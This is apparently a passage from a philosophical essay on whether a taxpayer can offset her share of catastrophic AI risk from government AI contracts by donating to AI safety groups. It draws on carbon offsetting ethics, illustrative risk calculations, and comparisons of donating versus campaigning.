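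Some philosophers would tell her to give the money to another cause. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey discusses Orri Stefánsson's view that we have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to offset our emissions, mainly because offsets don't protect the people we endangered. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that we have a stronger reason to buy an offset than to give to these charities if the offset meets even some of our duties to those people. This argument applies to a citizen offsetting her share of AI risk only if she has endangered someone.

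Timing is a greater problem for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity admit that offsets tend to take effect later than the emissions. But they assume that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years, so offsetting a lifetime's emissions one year late still reduces their expected harm from six months of lost life to about four hours. If a contract raises the risk of catastrophe in 2027 and the research a donor funds is ready in 2029, the whole period of danger could pass before the research can help.

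### Does a taxpayer have anything to offset?

Two of Broome's reasons for calling emissions unjust are that we make them for our own benefit and could easily avoid them. Neither applies to a dissenter's taxes, which she has to pay. Barry and Cullity's comparison with doing nothing also favors her, because the people at risk would be in the same danger if she had paid no tax.

It is doubtful that paying taxes gives a citizen anything to offset, because the Pentagon doesn't buy less AI when one taxpayer earns less. Flying is different because airlines add flights when enough people buy tickets, even though her own flight would have left without her.

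If she also has a ChatGPT subscription, she should cancel it rather than offset it, just as Broome tells people to turn off the lights before they buy offsets for the electricity. Barry and Cullity would not accept funding a campaign against OpenAI as an offset for keeping the subscription, because the campaign works by stopping other people from imposing risks.

The taxpayer may have a remedial duty as a citizen, and donating is one way to fulfill it. How much she owes then depends on her fair share of the work of reducing the danger, not on how much danger she added. If she already owes the donation as a citizen, she can't also use it to excuse owning shares in a developer, just as the boater can't claim the extraction that the town paid for.

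Beerbohm would say that the citizen does have something to offset, because she supports the state that does the spending. Her share is worth trying to estimate.

### Five dollars, 500 dollars or 50,000

These figures are only illustrative. Suppose Americans file 160 million income tax returns a year and each return covers an equal share of federal spending. If the government paid the four 2025 awards up to their combined ceiling of $800 million, each return's share would be $5.

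Calculating the share from expected harm gives a very different result. Suppose the awards raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 0.00005 of a death per tax return. At 10 million dollars a life, each return's share of the harm comes to 500 dollars.

| Assumed rise in the risk | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per return | Value per return |
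|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 0.000005 | 50 dollars |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.00005 | 500 dollars |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.005 | 50,000 dollars |

The answer depends almost entirely on the guess about risk. Multiplying the assumed risk by a hundred multiplies the bill by a hundred, although nothing about the taxpayer has changed. The amount in the last row would total 8 trillion dollars across all tax returns, more than the federal government spends in a year. Anyone who believed that risk estimate should be trying to stop the contracts rather than calculating a donation to offset them.

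The 5 dollars is much less of a guess because it rests on published ceilings. But it measures what she paid rather than what the payment did, and a small payment can do great harm.

The 500 dollars is what her share of the harm is worth, so it is closer to what she would owe in compensation than to the price of an offset. An offset costs whatever it takes to remove the same amount of risk. If 80 million dollars in donations could lower the risk by one in a million, offsetting one return's share would cost 50 cents. If it took 8 billion dollars, it would cost 50 dollars. A company that sells carbon offsets can quote a price per tonne, even if buyers sometimes have reason to doubt that the full tonne was offset. There is no such price for a grant to a safety laboratory, because nobody can measure how much risk the grant removes.

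### Could a donation make things worse?

A donation to AI safety might even increase the risk. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, recommends spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, points out that developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A donor who pays for work that a developer would have done anyway mostly saves the developer money.

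The post also argues that fixing small problems may prevent the accidents that would alarm governments into acting. This may be true, but it would be a terrible reason to leave a known fault in place. Someone who did that would be risking other people's safety for a greater good, which is what critics accuse the government of doing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence. Giving each company more resources always brings it sooner, but whether this makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market. The model is therefore a further reason to doubt that a donation lowers the risk if it frees up a developer's money. It is equally a reason to doubt that the Pentagon's money raises the risk.

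A donor can avoid much of this problem by choosing work that developers have little reason to pay for. The forum post suggests policy advocacy and research on how countries could verify a treaty. The donor has a reason to give if the evidence she can reasonably find suggests that her gift is more likely to help than to harm, but she can't claim that it cancels a particular amount of risk.

### What AI safety donations achieve

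The evidence on results is thin, and much of it comes from interested parties. In the summer of 2026 a company that sells an AI forecasting tool used it to predict what donations would do for 18 AI safety projects. Four of the forecasts in FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* show the range:

| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance with no gift | Chance with the full amount | Full amount |
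|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers from outside the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 70% | 1 million dollars |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | 40% | 59% | 1.13 million dollars |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | 7% | 15% | 450,000 dollars |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its research methods | 46% | 49% | 589,000 dollars |

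If every dollar helps equally, giving 500 dollars to PauseAI US would raise the chance of getting those ten signatures by about 1 in 11,000. Early dollars may help more. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post about the same study, gives a 10 percent chance for the first 100,000 dollars, or about 1 in 6,700 for a gift of 500.

These predictions are about signatures and citations, and none of them measures a change in the risk of catastrophe. They are also shaky. When the company gave the ControlAI question to another AI system, that system put the chance without a gift at 55 percent instead of 39. This 16-point gap is larger than the predicted effect of full funding for ten of the 18 projects.

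The groups in the study were asking for little money. Their 18 projects needed just under 16 million dollars in total, which one in fifty tax filers could have covered by giving 5 dollars each. Other sums in the field are also modest. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports costs of about 100,000 pounds a year for that group, and Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that its catastrophic risks fund gave a little over a million dollars to frontier AI projects in six months. So 5 dollars might be a respectable share of what these groups can use, even though it is a very poor measure of the harm.

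### Buying one's way out

People may stop acting politically once they have paid. Thau had this worry about marchers who felt free of complicity, and donating could have the same effect as marching. Broome's view doesn't support stopping, because he thinks the best route to solving climate change is political action to make governments do what they should, and he treats this as a separate duty of citizens. A citizen offsetting her share of AI risk can also give to political campaigns, which at least keeps somebody trying to influence Congress, but only she can cast her vote.

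Another concern is that wealthy people could use offsetting to buy permission to do harm. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the view that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting. On that view, an average American could pay 210 dollars and keep emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt. The paper mentions the indulgences that sinners could obtain by donating to the Catholic Church, which sanctioned them until 1567. The comparison fits an investor who lobbies for government AI contracts and then funds a safety institute. He should stop lobbying, however much he gives. The comparison fits the dissenting taxpayer less well, because she isn't trying to buy permission to do anything.

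If everyone owed the same sum, rich people could meet a civic duty more easily than poor people. It would be fairer to base the sum on hours of work. If a fair share is ten hours, someone who earns 30 dollars an hour could give 300 dollars instead, and a lawyer who earns 600 could give 6,000. A rich donor might not notice even that amount, so she could reasonably owe more than ten hours' pay.

An offset only has to match the added risk. If a contract raises the chance of a disaster by one in a million and a donation lowers it by one in a million at the same time, people are in no more danger than before. This is true even if the disaster would kill everyone on earth, a loss no sum of money could compensate for.

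John and his colleagues would object that if people can offset a small wrong, they can presumably offset one that is very slightly worse, and so on up to arson. Either every wrong can be offset or there is a sharp and arbitrary point at which offsetting stops working. They conclude that carbon offsetting fails. Their argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, which few people take to show that there are no heaps. But they are surely right that some acts are too serious to offset, and knowingly risking eight billion lives seems to be one of them. An official who signs a contract that she knows to be reckless can't make up for it with a donation.

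### Money or hours

ControlAI's work in Britain allows a rough comparison between paying campaigners and campaigning oneself. The group asks lawmakers to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about three full-time advisers got 125 lawmakers to sign in sixteen months. Supporters also sent more than 10,000 emails, which accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 of the signatures. Both writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

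The three advisers worked about 7,700 hours, assuming 160 hours a month each, or roughly 65 hours for each signature that the emails didn't produce. If a volunteer can send ten emails an hour, the emails took between 100 and 200 hours per signature. If an adviser's hour costs 50 dollars, a 500-dollar donation pays for ten hours of work and gains about 0.15 of a signature. A dissenter who values her time at 25 dollars an hour could instead spend 20 hours, worth the same 500 dollars to her, sending 200 emails, which would gain between 0.1 and 0.2 of a signature.

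The two results are close, and different assumptions could easily favor either one. If all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees are counted, each signature took about 260 hours of work and her 500 dollars gains only 0.04 of a signature, although those employees did other work too. On the other hand, 200 emails from one woman would impress lawmakers less than one email each from 200 people, so she would do better to spend her 20 hours persuading others to write. Either way, passing a law takes much more than a signature.

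Donations can still achieve some things that a citizen's own time can't. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to its *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), and few volunteers could do that. Giving also suits people who find protest unusually difficult, such as a man who looks after his mother or a permanent resident who fears arrest. But members of Congress listen particularly to their own constituents, so a donation can't replace contacting them personally.

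If the opposition voter earns 40 dollars an hour and has no free evenings, he could give 360 dollars in place of nine of his ten hours. He should spend the tenth writing to his representative, who can see from his address that he lives in her district.
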